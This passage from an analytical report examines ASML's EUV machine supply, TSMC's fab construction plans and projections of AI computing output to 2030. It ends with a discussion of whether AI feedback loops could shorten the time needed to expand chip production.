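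Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to send the light through a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turning them into a glowing plasma. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The machine therefore needs a very strong light source and nearly perfect mirrors.

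ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades developing an EUV lithography machine that could run in a fab. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, still sell older kinds of lithography machine but never brought an EUV machine to market. A new competitor would have to develop the light source, the mirrors and the moving stages, then persuade a chipmaker to risk expensive wafers on the machine.

### Shipments from 2024 to 2028

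ASML's standard EUV machines are called low-NA (low numerical aperture). ASML (2026) announced in July that it planned to add 30% to its low-NA capacity for 2027 and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028.

| | Low-NA EUV machines | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at most about 43 | about the same as 2024 |
| 2026 | about 65 | over 50% |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | 30% |
| 2028 (under study in July) | about 110 | 30% |

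The 2025 figure is calculated from a remark in a transcript on Earnings Whispers that 65 machines would be more than 50% above the previous year. The comparison with 2024 is a forecast ASML made during 2025, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

Newer machines also process more wafers. ASML expected its customers to add 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of machines. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that 30% more machines in 2027 would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If the average machine was as productive in 2026 as in 2025, the capacity that ASML ships each year will grow about 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2027, while the number of machines it ships each year doubles.

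Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they already have. In an interview published by ASML (2026), Dassen said many upgrades are largely software, so they improve productivity immediately and take little machine time. If customers had 250 EUV machines running, making each 10% faster would add as much capacity as 25 new ones. Faster EUV machines increase the output of finished wafers only if the rest of the production line can keep up.

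High-NA machines, which print still finer patterns, will do little for TSMC's output this decade. Intel already uses them for some of its processors, but TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough, according to 张's transcript of the October call. The machines expose only half the standard field at a time, or 429 mm², so a GPU die of 814 mm² would need two exposures joined very precisely.

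### Prices and waiting times

ASML's accounts give a rough average price for an EUV machine. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that in October the company expected sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026. Service and upgrades should bring in about €11 billion of that. EUV machines made up 58% of equipment revenue in the second quarter. If their share for the whole year is between 50% and 58%, the average price is €260 million to €300 million per machine. That average includes a few more expensive High-NA machines, so a low-NA machine probably costs somewhat less.

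Dassen said in July that ASML now has more power to raise prices, but that long waiting times would delay the effect. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML planned price increases across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer.

By July ASML had nearly all the orders it needed to fill its EUV capacity for 2027, and many for 2028. A chipmaker that ordered a machine then without a reserved place would probably have waited at least 17 months, until 2028, to receive it. By October some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

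### Zeiss and the other suppliers

ASML assembles its machines from parts that other specialists make, and these suppliers have to expand too. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines and the lenses for immersion machines. Trumpf, also German, supplies the laser that hits the tin droplets.

Immersion machines print most of the layers that don't need EUV, so a fab can't do without them. ASML's output of these machines was low in the first half of 2026 because in 2025 it had told Zeiss to prepare optics for far fewer of them than customers turned out to want in 2026, Dassen said, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML expected to make up for it in the second half and ship about 130 machines over the year, roughly as many as in 2025.

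A decision made in 2025 was still limiting shipments in the spring of 2026, which suggests that Zeiss needs between half a year and more than a year to change its production rate. That was when ASML was only returning to its 2025 output. Making 30% more optics than ever before in both 2027 and 2028 would presumably require new equipment and trained staff at Zeiss, which take longer to add.

Optics also limit which models ASML can sell. An older EUV model, the D, uses a particular optical unit from Zeiss, and ASML expected to use up its last units in 2026. Customers will have to buy the faster, more expensive successors instead. An analyst had assumed that ASML would keep shipping the D because demand for 3-nanometre chips was lasting longer than expected.

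ASML itself has more room to expand. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that both 30% increases would fit into its existing cleanrooms. It can also raise output at fairly short notice. In April it expected to ship at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and in July it expected to ship 65. In September it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, but a site started that late is very unlikely to add many machines before 2028.

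### How many machines 100,000 wafers a month need

A wafer passes through an EUV machine once for every layer that needs EUV, so the number of finished wafers is much smaller than the number of exposures:

finished wafers per month = wafers exposed per hour × hours in a month × availability ÷ EUV layers per wafer

Availability here means the fraction of time the machine spends exposing wafers that will be sold. TSMC doesn't publish these values for its 3-nanometre lines, so the inputs below are assumptions, with a wide range around the middle case.

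| | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| Hours in a month | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| Availability | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| EUV layers per wafer | 25 | 20 | 19 |
| Finished wafers per machine per month | 2,800 | 4,650 | 6,900 |
| Machines for 100,000 wafers a month | 36 | 22 | 15 |
| Share of ASML's 2026 shipments | 55% | 34% | 23% |

The middle case is close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 60,000 finished wafers a year, or 5,000 a month, although theirs was for 5-nanometre chips and older machines.

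A new fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month would therefore need about a third of the EUV machines ASML ships in 2026, or half of those it shipped in 2025. TSMC can't buy the whole supply, because Samsung, Intel and the memory makers also need EUV machines. Memory makers accounted for 49% of ASML's equipment sales in the second quarter of 2026. ASML expected its sales to them to grow by more than 75% over the year, compared with 25% for makers of advanced processors. If half of the 65 machines went to memory makers, the fab would need two thirds of the rest.

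AI demand drives both kinds of order. Memory makers are adding wafer capacity for HBM and for ordinary memory, and their newest processes use EUV for more layers than earlier ones did.

Higher machine prices would do little to reduce this demand. At €280 million each, 22 machines cost about €6.2 billion. Over five years they would help make 6 million wafers, so they add around €1,000 to the cost of each wafer. A 10% price increase from ASML would add another €100, or about 0.5% of the price of a 3-nanometre wafer.

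### TSMC's equipment needs nearly doubled

By the end of March 2026, TSMC needed 1.5 times as many chipmaking machines as it had projected in late 2025, and by July it needed 1.9 times as many. Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's senior operating executives, gave these figures at the Semicon Taiwan trade fair in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. TSMC attributed the increase to the number of fabs it was building in Taiwan and the United States.

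TSMC's capital budget for 2026 rose much less, by about 15% between January and July, probably in part because TSMC will receive and pay for many of the additional machines in later years. The count may also include many cheaper machines, such as testers, which cost far less than EUV machines. Hou's figures therefore don't mean that TSMC's capacity will grow 1.9 times as fast as planned. Even so, TSMC's own forecast was badly out of date within months, which shows how hard it is for suppliers to prepare.

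The shortages of testers and packaging machines in 2026 should be easier to fix, because many of these machines are simpler than lithography equipment and have more than one maker.

### How TSMC's account changed between July and October

On the July call, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company worked with its equipment suppliers well in advance, and "Thus, we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans." In October he again mentioned this early planning but described the supply of equipment as tight, according to 张.

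By Hou's account, TSMC's needs had already reached 1.9 times the original projection in July, so a sudden jump after that month can't be the whole explanation. In July Fouquet told analysts that ASML had enough capacity to meet demand, although demand was still changing. But in October he said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", and that ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028.

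Huang's two statements are compatible. A company that ordered early can expect its machines on time even during a shortage, and he didn't say in October that any fab would be late. But he also didn't repeat that there would be no bottlenecks. TSMC also has a reason to sound confident, because customers who doubt its expansion may turn to Samsung or Intel. When an analyst asked in July whether competitors might take ASML's additional machines, Wei talked about technology and customers' trust, but not about how many machines TSMC had secured.

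### Whether machines or cleanrooms limit output

Cleanroom space was probably a tighter limit than the supply of machines at TSMC in 2026, as Chiam and colleagues judged in March. ASML said its higher output had let it meet customers' requests for additional machines that year.

A machine takes 9 to 12 months to install and qualify in a new fab, so most of the wafers TSMC made in 2026 came from machines that had arrived by 2025. ASML shipped about as many EUV machines in 2025 as in 2024, and it was preparing to make fewer immersion machines. It would probably not have planned that cut if chipmakers had been asking for more than it could build. Chipmakers' cautious orders and building plans contributed more to the 2026 shortage than any limit at ASML did.

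The main evidence that the supply of machines limits chip production is the unexplained wait for machines at TSMC's second fab in Arizona. If the machines were delivered late, their supply was already the limit at that site.

By 2028, machines are more likely to be the limit. TSMC has almost 20 fabs under construction, including some for packaging, and many of their cleanrooms should be ready by then. If a dozen of them are wafer fabs with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month each, they would need 77 EUV machines in the middle case and almost 130 in the slow case. The machines would have to arrive by about the end of 2027 to be in production by the end of 2028, and ASML plans to ship only 150 in 2026 and 2027 combined. TSMC would need at least half of those 150 in the middle case, and more if its 2-nanometre wafers require additional EUV layers.

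TSMC might still get the machines it needs, because it is ASML's largest customer and plans years ahead. Other chipmakers, including the memory makers, would then face the shortage, and AI companies could have processor dies without enough HBM for them.

It is less clear whether the supply of machines will limit chip production in 2029 and 2030. Increasing output from 65 machines in 2026 to 110 in 2028 would give chipmakers far more equipment each year, and the new campus in Eindhoven could add to that. But to go much further, ASML and Zeiss may have to build new production space, and like TSMC, they would have to decide whether to build before customers have committed to buying. Customers' interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030 makes that decision easier. If ASML expands early enough, TSMC's construction could again become the slower step.

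## 2027 to 2030: the capacity being built and what it could yield

TSMC plans to open four more 3-nanometre fabs in 2027 and 2028 and to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Under mid-range assumptions about AI's share of wafers and about chip design, the industry could produce about ten times as much AI computing power in 2030 as in 2026. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024, production in 2030 would be 39 times the 2026 level.

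### TSMC's programme in late 2026

Most of the dates below come from 张's transcript of the October call. The date for Arizona's third fab is an estimate that assumes machines arrive in September 2027 and take 9 to 12 months to install and qualify.

| Site | Node | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, several phases | 2 nm | Began at the end of 2025, still expanding |
| Tainan, first additional fab | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
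| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second additional fab | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm family | June to September 2028 (estimate) |
| First A14 lines | A14 | 2028 |
| Arizona, the fabs added in July 2026 | 2 nm and newer | No date given |

TSMC doesn't say how large these fabs will be. If each of the four 3-nanometre fabs eventually processes 30,000 wafers a month, together they will add 120,000 wafers a month. Capacity was 160,000 to 175,000 in spring 2026, so that would be an increase of about 70%. If each fab takes one to two years to ramp up, they would reach full output at different times between early 2028 and the end of 2030.

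On the July call, an analyst cited a chart from TSMC's technology symposium showing 2-nanometre capacity growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and 3- and 5-nanometre capacity combined growing about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied only that the numbers were now bigger, according to TSMC's transcript. At 70% a year, 2-nanometre capacity would be 2.9 times as large in 2028 as in 2026, and the doubling planned for 2027 would provide more than half of that increase.

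News reports differ on how many fabs TSMC has under construction. After the October call, 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gave almost 25, while 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) gave almost 20. The lower number fits Wei's breakdown of 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, or 18 to 19 in total. TSMC's July transcript also gives 13 for Taiwan. These totals include packaging plants, and TSMC plans to spread construction over several years, so some of the plants may be little more than prepared sites.

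TSMC and the White House disagree about how much the company plans to invest in Arizona. On 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for the site's fifth phase, Wei mentioned an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion it announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by the $365 billion figure.

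The $265 billion is for 12 plants and a research centre. 黃俊凱 (2026) writes in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* that six wafer fabs and two packaging plants come from an earlier plan, and that the other four or so plants are also wafer fabs. But Wei said in July that the new buildings would include packaging, so the final number of wafer fabs could be between seven and ten.

TSMC has given no timetable for much of this investment, so the total is a poor guide to output before 2030. Between December 2020 and September 2026, Taiwan's government approved $44 billion of TSMC's investment in the United States, about a sixth of the plan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026).

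The sums TSMC's board authorises are closer to actual construction. The board approved about $146.6 billion during 2026 (EconoTimes, *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion*, 2026). That is more than twice what TSMC expects to spend that year, which suggests that spending will rise further. Nearly half of the November approval, $19.4 billion, was for advanced chipmaking machines.

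In October TSMC said it was too early to give a budget for 2027. Analysts' average forecast was $75 billion and UBS expected $90 billion, according to 张. Those figures would be 21% and 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 budget range. As in 2026, wafer capacity would grow less than spending.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Other foundries are unlikely to change the total much before 2030. Epoch AI assumes they have about 10% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre capacity. If they doubled that capacity, the extra wafers would equal 11% of TSMC's output, which TSMC could add in about six months if it grew 25% a year.

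Samsung is the furthest along. It makes 2-nanometre processors for its own phones and has orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, which are mainly for cars and robots. The Tesla contract, signed in July 2025 and running to the end of 2033, is worth $16.5 billion, or about $2 billion a year. At $20,000 a wafer, that would buy about 100,000 wafers a year, roughly 2% of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said he expects to buy several times as much. Samsung is preparing a fab in Taylor, Texas, for these chips. Tesla is already designing for Samsung's process, so large volumes are plausible in 2027 or 2028.

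Intel has made chips with its newest process, 18A, in Arizona since late 2025, mainly for its own laptop and server processors. Its packaging is more likely than its wafers to increase the supply of other companies' accelerators soon, because Amazon and Google can use it for dies made by TSMC. Moving production of the dies away from TSMC would take much longer. By Wei's figures, a company that chose Intel or Samsung to make a new accelerator at the end of 2026 would reach high-volume production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

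Musk's Terafab is the most ambitious project and the least certain. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026) reported in April that Terafab would start at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach a million, but gave no timetable. Intel had agreed to help, and Culpium guessed that Musk would license Intel's technology. By Culpium's count, TSMC needed 37 years to reach a million wafers a month, and most of those wafers come from older nodes.

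If Terafab's chips needed as much EUV work as TSMC's 3-nanometre chips, making a million wafers a month would take about 215 EUV machines, nearly twice as many as ASML hopes to ship to all its customers in 2028. The first stage is more realistic, but even its capacity would be about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in spring 2026. If construction began in early 2027, full output would come between 2030 and 2032, based on Wei's figures.

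TSMC's attitude to the project changed during the year. In April, Wei said that TSMC planned its capacity to meet customer demand rather than in response to competitors, according to Culpium. By October, when the two sides were in talks, he said he did not want to leave business to others. If TSMC ends up running Terafab, AI companies will not gain a second supplier, and TSMC will have to spread its staff and its share of the world's EUV machines over one more site.

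The projection below leaves out Chinese production, which is largely a separate supply. Export controls deny Chinese chipmakers EUV machines, so SMIC, China's largest foundry, has to make Huawei's AI chips with older immersion machines, which makes good yields harder to reach. The chips go mostly to Chinese data centres, where they can replace some of Nvidia's, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon can't use SMIC's lines to make more of their own.

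### A projection to 2030

The growth identity from the first section can turn these plans into a range for AI computing power. The calculation requires a 2026 starting point, a growth rate for total wafers, AI's future share of those wafers and a rate of improvement in computing power per wafer. The 2030 values are assumptions for this calculation, and neither TSMC nor any analyst has published them as a forecast.

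This count covers TSMC's wafers at 5 nanometres and all newer nodes. For 2026, it includes about 2.2 million wafers at 5 nanometres, if output stayed at its 2025 level, and about 2 million at 3 nanometres. If 2-nanometre sales reach $5 billion in the fourth quarter, they will total about $9 billion for the year, or about 0.3 million wafers at an assumed $30,000 each. The total for all these nodes is about 4.5 million wafers, about 30% more than in 2025.

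AI chips probably use about 35% of these wafers. SemiAnalysis's estimate for 3 nanometres implies 1.1 to 1.2 million wafers, and Blackwell and other 5-nanometre accelerators might need 400,000 to 500,000 more. This count includes the CPUs and networking chips that work alongside accelerators.

| | 2026 | 2030, low | 2030, middle | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in total wafers | | 12% | 20% | 28% |
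| Total wafers | 4.5 million | 7.1 million | 9.3 million | 12.1 million |
| AI's share | 35% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Wafers for AI chips | 1.6 million | 3.2 million | 5.6 million | 9.1 million |
| Yearly growth in computing power per AI wafer | | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The high case for total wafers assumes that growth continues at roughly its 2026 rate. It also matches the first quarter, when TSMC's total wafer shipments were 28% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth in six years according to Culpium. The low case assumes that TSMC slows its expansion after weak demand or long delays.

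In the middle case, TSMC would have to process about 400,000 more wafers a month in 2030 than in 2026, which is the full output of 13 fabs that can each process 30,000. TSMC has 18 or 19 fabs under construction, so this is possible even though some of them are for packaging. The high case would need 21 such fabs, so TSMC would have to build larger ones, start more very soon or get much more from its existing lines. TSMC would also need about 136 more EUV machines in the high case, almost half of what ASML could ship from 2027 to 2029 if its output levelled off at 110 a year.

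Other customers could get more wafers in 2030 than they do now even if AI takes a larger share, because the total would grow so much. They use about 2.9 million in 2026, and in 2030 they would get about 3.7 million in the middle case or 3.0 million in the high case. Phone and PC makers would still lose most of the growth they might otherwise have had.

Computing power per wafer has recently risen by 35 to 44% a year, and the middle case assumes a slower 30%. New process nodes alone won't provide that much. TSMC expects its A14 node to fit almost 20% more circuitry into a given area than its 2-nanometre node and to run 10 to 15% faster at the same power. If both gains translated fully into computing power, each wafer would provide 32 to 38% more, but the two nodes enter production more than two years apart, so the gain is roughly 10 to 15% a year. Chip designers would have to provide the rest,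 for example by giving more of each die to AI arithmetic or by using numbers with fewer bits. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers can double a chip's speed, but designers can't keep halving the number of bits.

| Growth from 2026 to 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| From more wafers | × 1.6 | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
| From AI's larger share | × 1.3 | × 1.7 | × 2.1 |
| From more computing power per wafer | × 2.1 | × 2.9 | × 3.8 |
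| All three together | × 4.2 | × 10 | × 22 |
| Average per year | × 1.4 | × 1.8 | × 2.2 |

Even in the high case, computing power would grow more slowly than the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. If AI chips took every leading-edge wafer by 2030 and everything else followed the middle case, computing power would rise 17-fold, less than half the 39-fold increase at the recent rate. If AI chips took a 60% share, TSMC would have to make eight times as many wafers in 2030 as in 2026 to keep up the recent rate, an increase of 68% a year.

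The contribution of AI's rising share of wafers to growth shrinks well before AI chips use all the wafers. The next table shows the middle case year by year, assuming that AI's share rises quickly at first, as accelerators take over the 3-nanometre lines, and then levels off. The last column gives the fraction of each year's growth that comes from the larger share, measured in logarithms so that the contributions of the three factors add up to 100%.

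| | Total wafers | AI's share | Growth in AI computing power | Part due to rising share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.5 million | 35% | | |
| 2027 | 5.4 million | 46% | × 2.05 | 38% |
| 2028 | 6.5 million | 54% | × 1.83 | 26% |
| 2029 | 7.8 million | 58% | × 1.68 | 14% |
| 2030 | 9.3 million | 60% | × 1.61 | 7% |

Total wafers grow by 20% and computing power per wafer by 30% each year in the table. Annual growth therefore slows from 2.05-fold to 1.61-fold only because AI's share of wafers grows more slowly.

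The starting share is the least certain input. If AI chips used only 25% of the wafers in 2026, reaching 60% would multiply their supply by 2.4 instead of 1.7, and the middle case would give 14-fold growth instead of tenfold. The three factors tend to move together. Weak AI demand would lower AI's share and make TSMC build less, so an outcome near the low or high case is more likely than if the factors varied independently.

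In 2026 the industry probably made about 23 million H100-equivalents, going by Epoch AI's count and recent growth. The low, middle and high cases would raise yearly production to roughly 100 million, 230 million and 500 million in 2030. The earlier central forecasts of about 300 million by Epoch AI and Dean fall between the middle and high cases. All three cases assume that packaging and memory supply keeps pace with wafer production.

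### How long AI demand will stay strong

On its January call, TSMC (2026) forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, a nine- or tenfold increase. Growth at that rate from the 2025 level would bring this revenue to $120 billion to $145 billion in 2029, about as much as TSMC's entire revenue in 2025. In July, Wei said growth would be stronger but gave no new figure because the forecast kept rising.

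The January outlook is close to the middle case, in which AI wafers grow by 42% a year from 2026 to 2029. If TSMC also earned 10% more from each wafer every year, revenue would grow by about 56% a year. A 10% annual increase is plausible because newer nodes cost more and packages are becoming larger. The stronger growth that Wei described in July would fall between the middle and high cases.

When an analyst asked whether TSMC would still be short of capacity at the end of 2027, Wei said he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he added, "Whether in between there's a dip or not, I'm not very sure." His forecast deserves some weight because TSMC sees its customers' product plans years ahead and checks their data centres. But those plans can all change at once if the cloud companies decide they have overspent.

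Two questions from an analyst on the July call suggested ways this could happen. The analyst thought TSMC's five largest customers were becoming a bigger part of its business than ever. Wei was not worried, because many new companies were entering the AI industry. The analyst also noted that some chip designers were financing the AI companies that use their chips. When a designer lends or invests money that comes back to it as chip orders, those orders are weaker evidence that AI is earning enough to pay for the chips. TSMC said it did not make such arrangements itself, but it still makes the chips bought with that money.

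If AI companies bought no more chips in 2028 than in 2027, TSMC would sell only 2.5 million AI wafers in the middle case, instead of the 3.5 million it had expected to make. The shortfall of 1 million wafers would be about 16% of its leading-edge capacity. Phone makers might use some of that capacity, especially if they had been short of wafers, but probably not all of it at once.

TSMC has delayed fabs before, and it could respond by leaving new cleanrooms empty and postponing machine orders. The fabs it had already equipped would keep running, so AI companies could get more wafers quickly when demand recovered. A fab that TSMC put off starting in 2028 would have reached full output between 2031 and 2033, so that delay would cause a shortage mainly after 2030. Leaving finished cleanrooms empty would affect supply sooner, because without machines on order, TSMC would need at least 9 to 12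 months to start production in them and another one to two years to fill them. A weak year in 2028 could therefore limit AI chip production in 2030, even if demand returned in 2029.

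## Whether AI can shorten the time it takes to expand chip production

AI could speed up the expansion of chip production through two feedback loops. In one, sales of AI chips pay for new fabs, which make more AI chips. In the other, AI systems help design chips and build and run fabs. The first loop is already operating, but more money hasn't made fabs much quicker to build. AI labour might speed up construction, although the gains TSMC has reported so far are very small.

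### AI sales pay for fabs that open years later

TSMC can easily afford to expand. It told investors in January 2026 that its operations brought in NT$2.3 trillion in cash in 2025, and that it spent NT$1.3 trillion of this on buildings and machines. At the end of June 2026 it held $110 billion in cash and securities. In October 2025 TSMC expected its revenue to keep growing faster than its capital spending, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's call. But by July 2026 it planned to increase capital spending by 47 to 56% that year and expected revenue to grow by slightly more than 40%.

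Little of this money can produce wafers right away. S&P Global (2026) put TSMC's fab utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter, so filling the fabs completely would have added only 3.5% to output. Any larger increase must come mostly from new capacity, and TSMC has to decide how much to build years before it knows the demand.

Suppose a foundry plans three years ahead and expects demand to grow by 45% a year, but demand grows by 60%. After three years, the foundry can make 3.05 times as many chips as at the start (1.45³), while customers want 4.10 times as many (1.6³). Demand is then 34% above supply, even though the foundry built everything on time.

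| Years from planning to output | Demand above supply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 64% |

These growth rates are close to TSMC's own forecasts for AI accelerator revenue. Until late 2025 it expected growth in the mid-forties percent a year, and in January 2026 it raised that to the mid-to-high fifties. Correcting a forecast doesn't add capacity for some time either. If the foundry in the example notices its mistake after one year, the extra fabs open in year four, when demand is already 48% above the original plan.

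The same delay makes it risky to build extra capacity just in case. If demand grew by only 30% a year, 28% of the foundry's capacity would be idle after three years. A shorter lead time would reduce both risks because the foundry would not have to forecast so far ahead.

### Epoch AI's argument that larger investments take longer

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that lead times would soon slow the growth of computing power at AI companies. A small company can rent GPUs almost immediately, but one that wants far more computing power has to wait for someone to build data centres, then power plants, and eventually fabs.

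| What has to happen | A company's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Add many machines to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

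From the top of the table to the bottom, the investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase in investment.

The argument also depends on how investors behave. Epoch AI thinks they won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they can't be sure it will earn enough. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the resulting AI products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer as lead times grow.

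Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected the cluster around 2035.

Under the one-year rule, the lead time is only about 1.8 years longer at $1 trillion than at $15 billion, because a 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold steps. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because the waits add up from one round to the next. For example, a two-year wait in one round and a three-year wait in the next would add five years in total. Much of that delay disappears if investors approve the next round before seeing the results of the last.

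Epoch AI discusses several other weaknesses. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before its release. Builders can also work much faster than usual, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The size of the effect is uncertain too. The essay's main estimate is about a year for each tenfold increase, but its closing discussion uses eight months and calls four months plausible. The argument also concerns a company's total computing power, so for another year or two the company could keep enlarging its training runs by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

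### Spending since 2025

Investment has not slowed so far. TSMC's capital spending grew by 37% in 2025 and was set to grow faster in 2026. Five large technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI expected. Cloud companies told Wei they had arranged electricity five or six years ahead, so they had not waited for the returns on one generation of data centres before planning the next. But this is a weak test of the forecast, which concerns only OpenAI's hardware into the 2030s. OpenAI's growth could slow while the industry's total spending keeps rising.

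The physical part of the argument has matched events better. By 2026 AI companies together wanted more 3-nanometre chips than TSMC could make, and TSMC decided to build more fabs. In the table, one company's investment would require new fabs at $300 billion. But several companies buy from TSMC, so their combined orders can require a new fab long before any one of them invests that much.

Musk's projects may show how far money and determination can shorten these delays. Finishing a data centre in 122 days mainly required installing equipment that other companies had already made. Terafab also needs a working manufacturing process and machines that take years to obtain. When a shareholder asked about Terafab in June 2026, Wei said "good luck" and predicted that it would take "quite long", according to KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. Wei had reason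 to play down a competitor's project, but TSMC's record in Arizona supports his prediction.

### What AI already does in TSMC's fabs

TSMC automated much of its production before the current generation of AI. Its systems route each batch of wafers to its next machine, tune the machines, control the process, diagnose faults and inspect the results, according to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*. TSMC is adding generative AI to help its engineers use what the company has learned. Its annual report for 2025 also describes AI tools that help customers create and check chip designs faster.

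In January 2026, Wei put AI's benefit to production at "1% or 2%", citing it as evidence that AI demand was real. He did not explain how TSMC had measured the gain or over what period. On the October 2024 call, he had said that a 1% improvement would be worth about $1 billion a year, according to eeNews Europe's *AI is not a bubble and TSMC is not a monopolist*. TSMC's 2024 revenue was about $90 billion, so the dollar figure seems to be 1% of revenue and adds no independent evidence.

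Even if AI raised output by another 2% every year, it would add only 8% over four years. In the middle case from the previous section, new fabs and other expansion would roughly double TSMC's leading-edge output over the same period. But these AI gains came from tools that assisted engineers, so they don't show what systems able to do all of an engineer's work could achieve.

### Why very capable AI might still speed up fabs only a little

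If AI could do every office job in the chip industry ten times as fast as people, planning construction, preparing permit applications and analysing defects would take much less time. But builders would still have to wait about a month for concrete to reach full strength, and crews would still have to install thousands of pipes and connect the machines.

TSMC's Arizona schedules give a rough idea of how much time this would save. Permits take about 6 months, construction 20, installation and qualification about 10, and the ramp perhaps 18, for a total of 54 months. If office work takes up a quarter of that time, doing it ten times as fast would shorten the project to 42 months, and doing it instantly would shorten it only to about 40. If office work takes up half of the time, the tenfold speedup would shorten the project to 30 months. Nobody has published the real share, and getting the full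 saving in permits would also require regulators to decide faster.

Improving yield has a similar limit. A 3-nanometre wafer takes about four months to process, so an 18-month ramp leaves time for only about four rounds of testing. In each round, engineers change the process, wait for finished chips and use the results to choose the next change. AI could pick better changes, test many in parallel and learn more from measurements taken along the way. But it could not get results from finished chips sooner unless the wafers moved through the fab faster. Simulations could replace some of these tests, but engineers can't fully predict how the thousands of process steps affect each other.

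For a new fab to open earlier, AI would have to speed up physical work at suppliers such as ASML and Zeiss as well as at TSMC. Humanoid robots would be useful mainly in construction, installation and repairs, where a mistake can damage a very expensive machine. They would help less with day-to-day production, because specialised machines already move and process the wafers.

AI could relieve the shortage of experienced engineers, which Negele and colleagues considered the main limit, and help train technicians. On this view, expansion would become easier to manage and somewhat faster, but a new fab would still take years.

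### The case for a much larger effect

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could contribute to its own progress. AI could write better AI software, design better chips and chipmaking technology, or, together with robots, build and run more chip factories. The paper calls the second the chip technology loop and the third the chip production loop.

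The chip technology loop needs no new fabs, so the delay is shorter. If AI designs a better chip, TSMC can make it on existing lines and get more computing power from each wafer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chipmakers can start producing some new designs within weeks, but need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. At TSMC, the first finished accelerators would arrive after about half a year.

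*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion note by the same three researchers, estimates the strength of each loop as the number of times output doubles when the total effort put in doubles. If that number is more than one, each round of progress takes less time than the last.

For chip technology, the paper starts from evidence that each doubling of all research inputs led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. It attributes 60% of the inputs to people's thinking, which lowers the figure to three. It then doubles the figure to six, because better chips can run more capable AI as well as more copies of it, and reduces it to about four because easy improvements run out. The paper puts the chance that this loop alone would produce accelerating progress at about 65%, if regulation and other human decisions don't slow it.

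Their argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can do all the physical work, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate. They put the chance of this at about 80%, again leaving out human obstacles, and describe all these odds as very rough.

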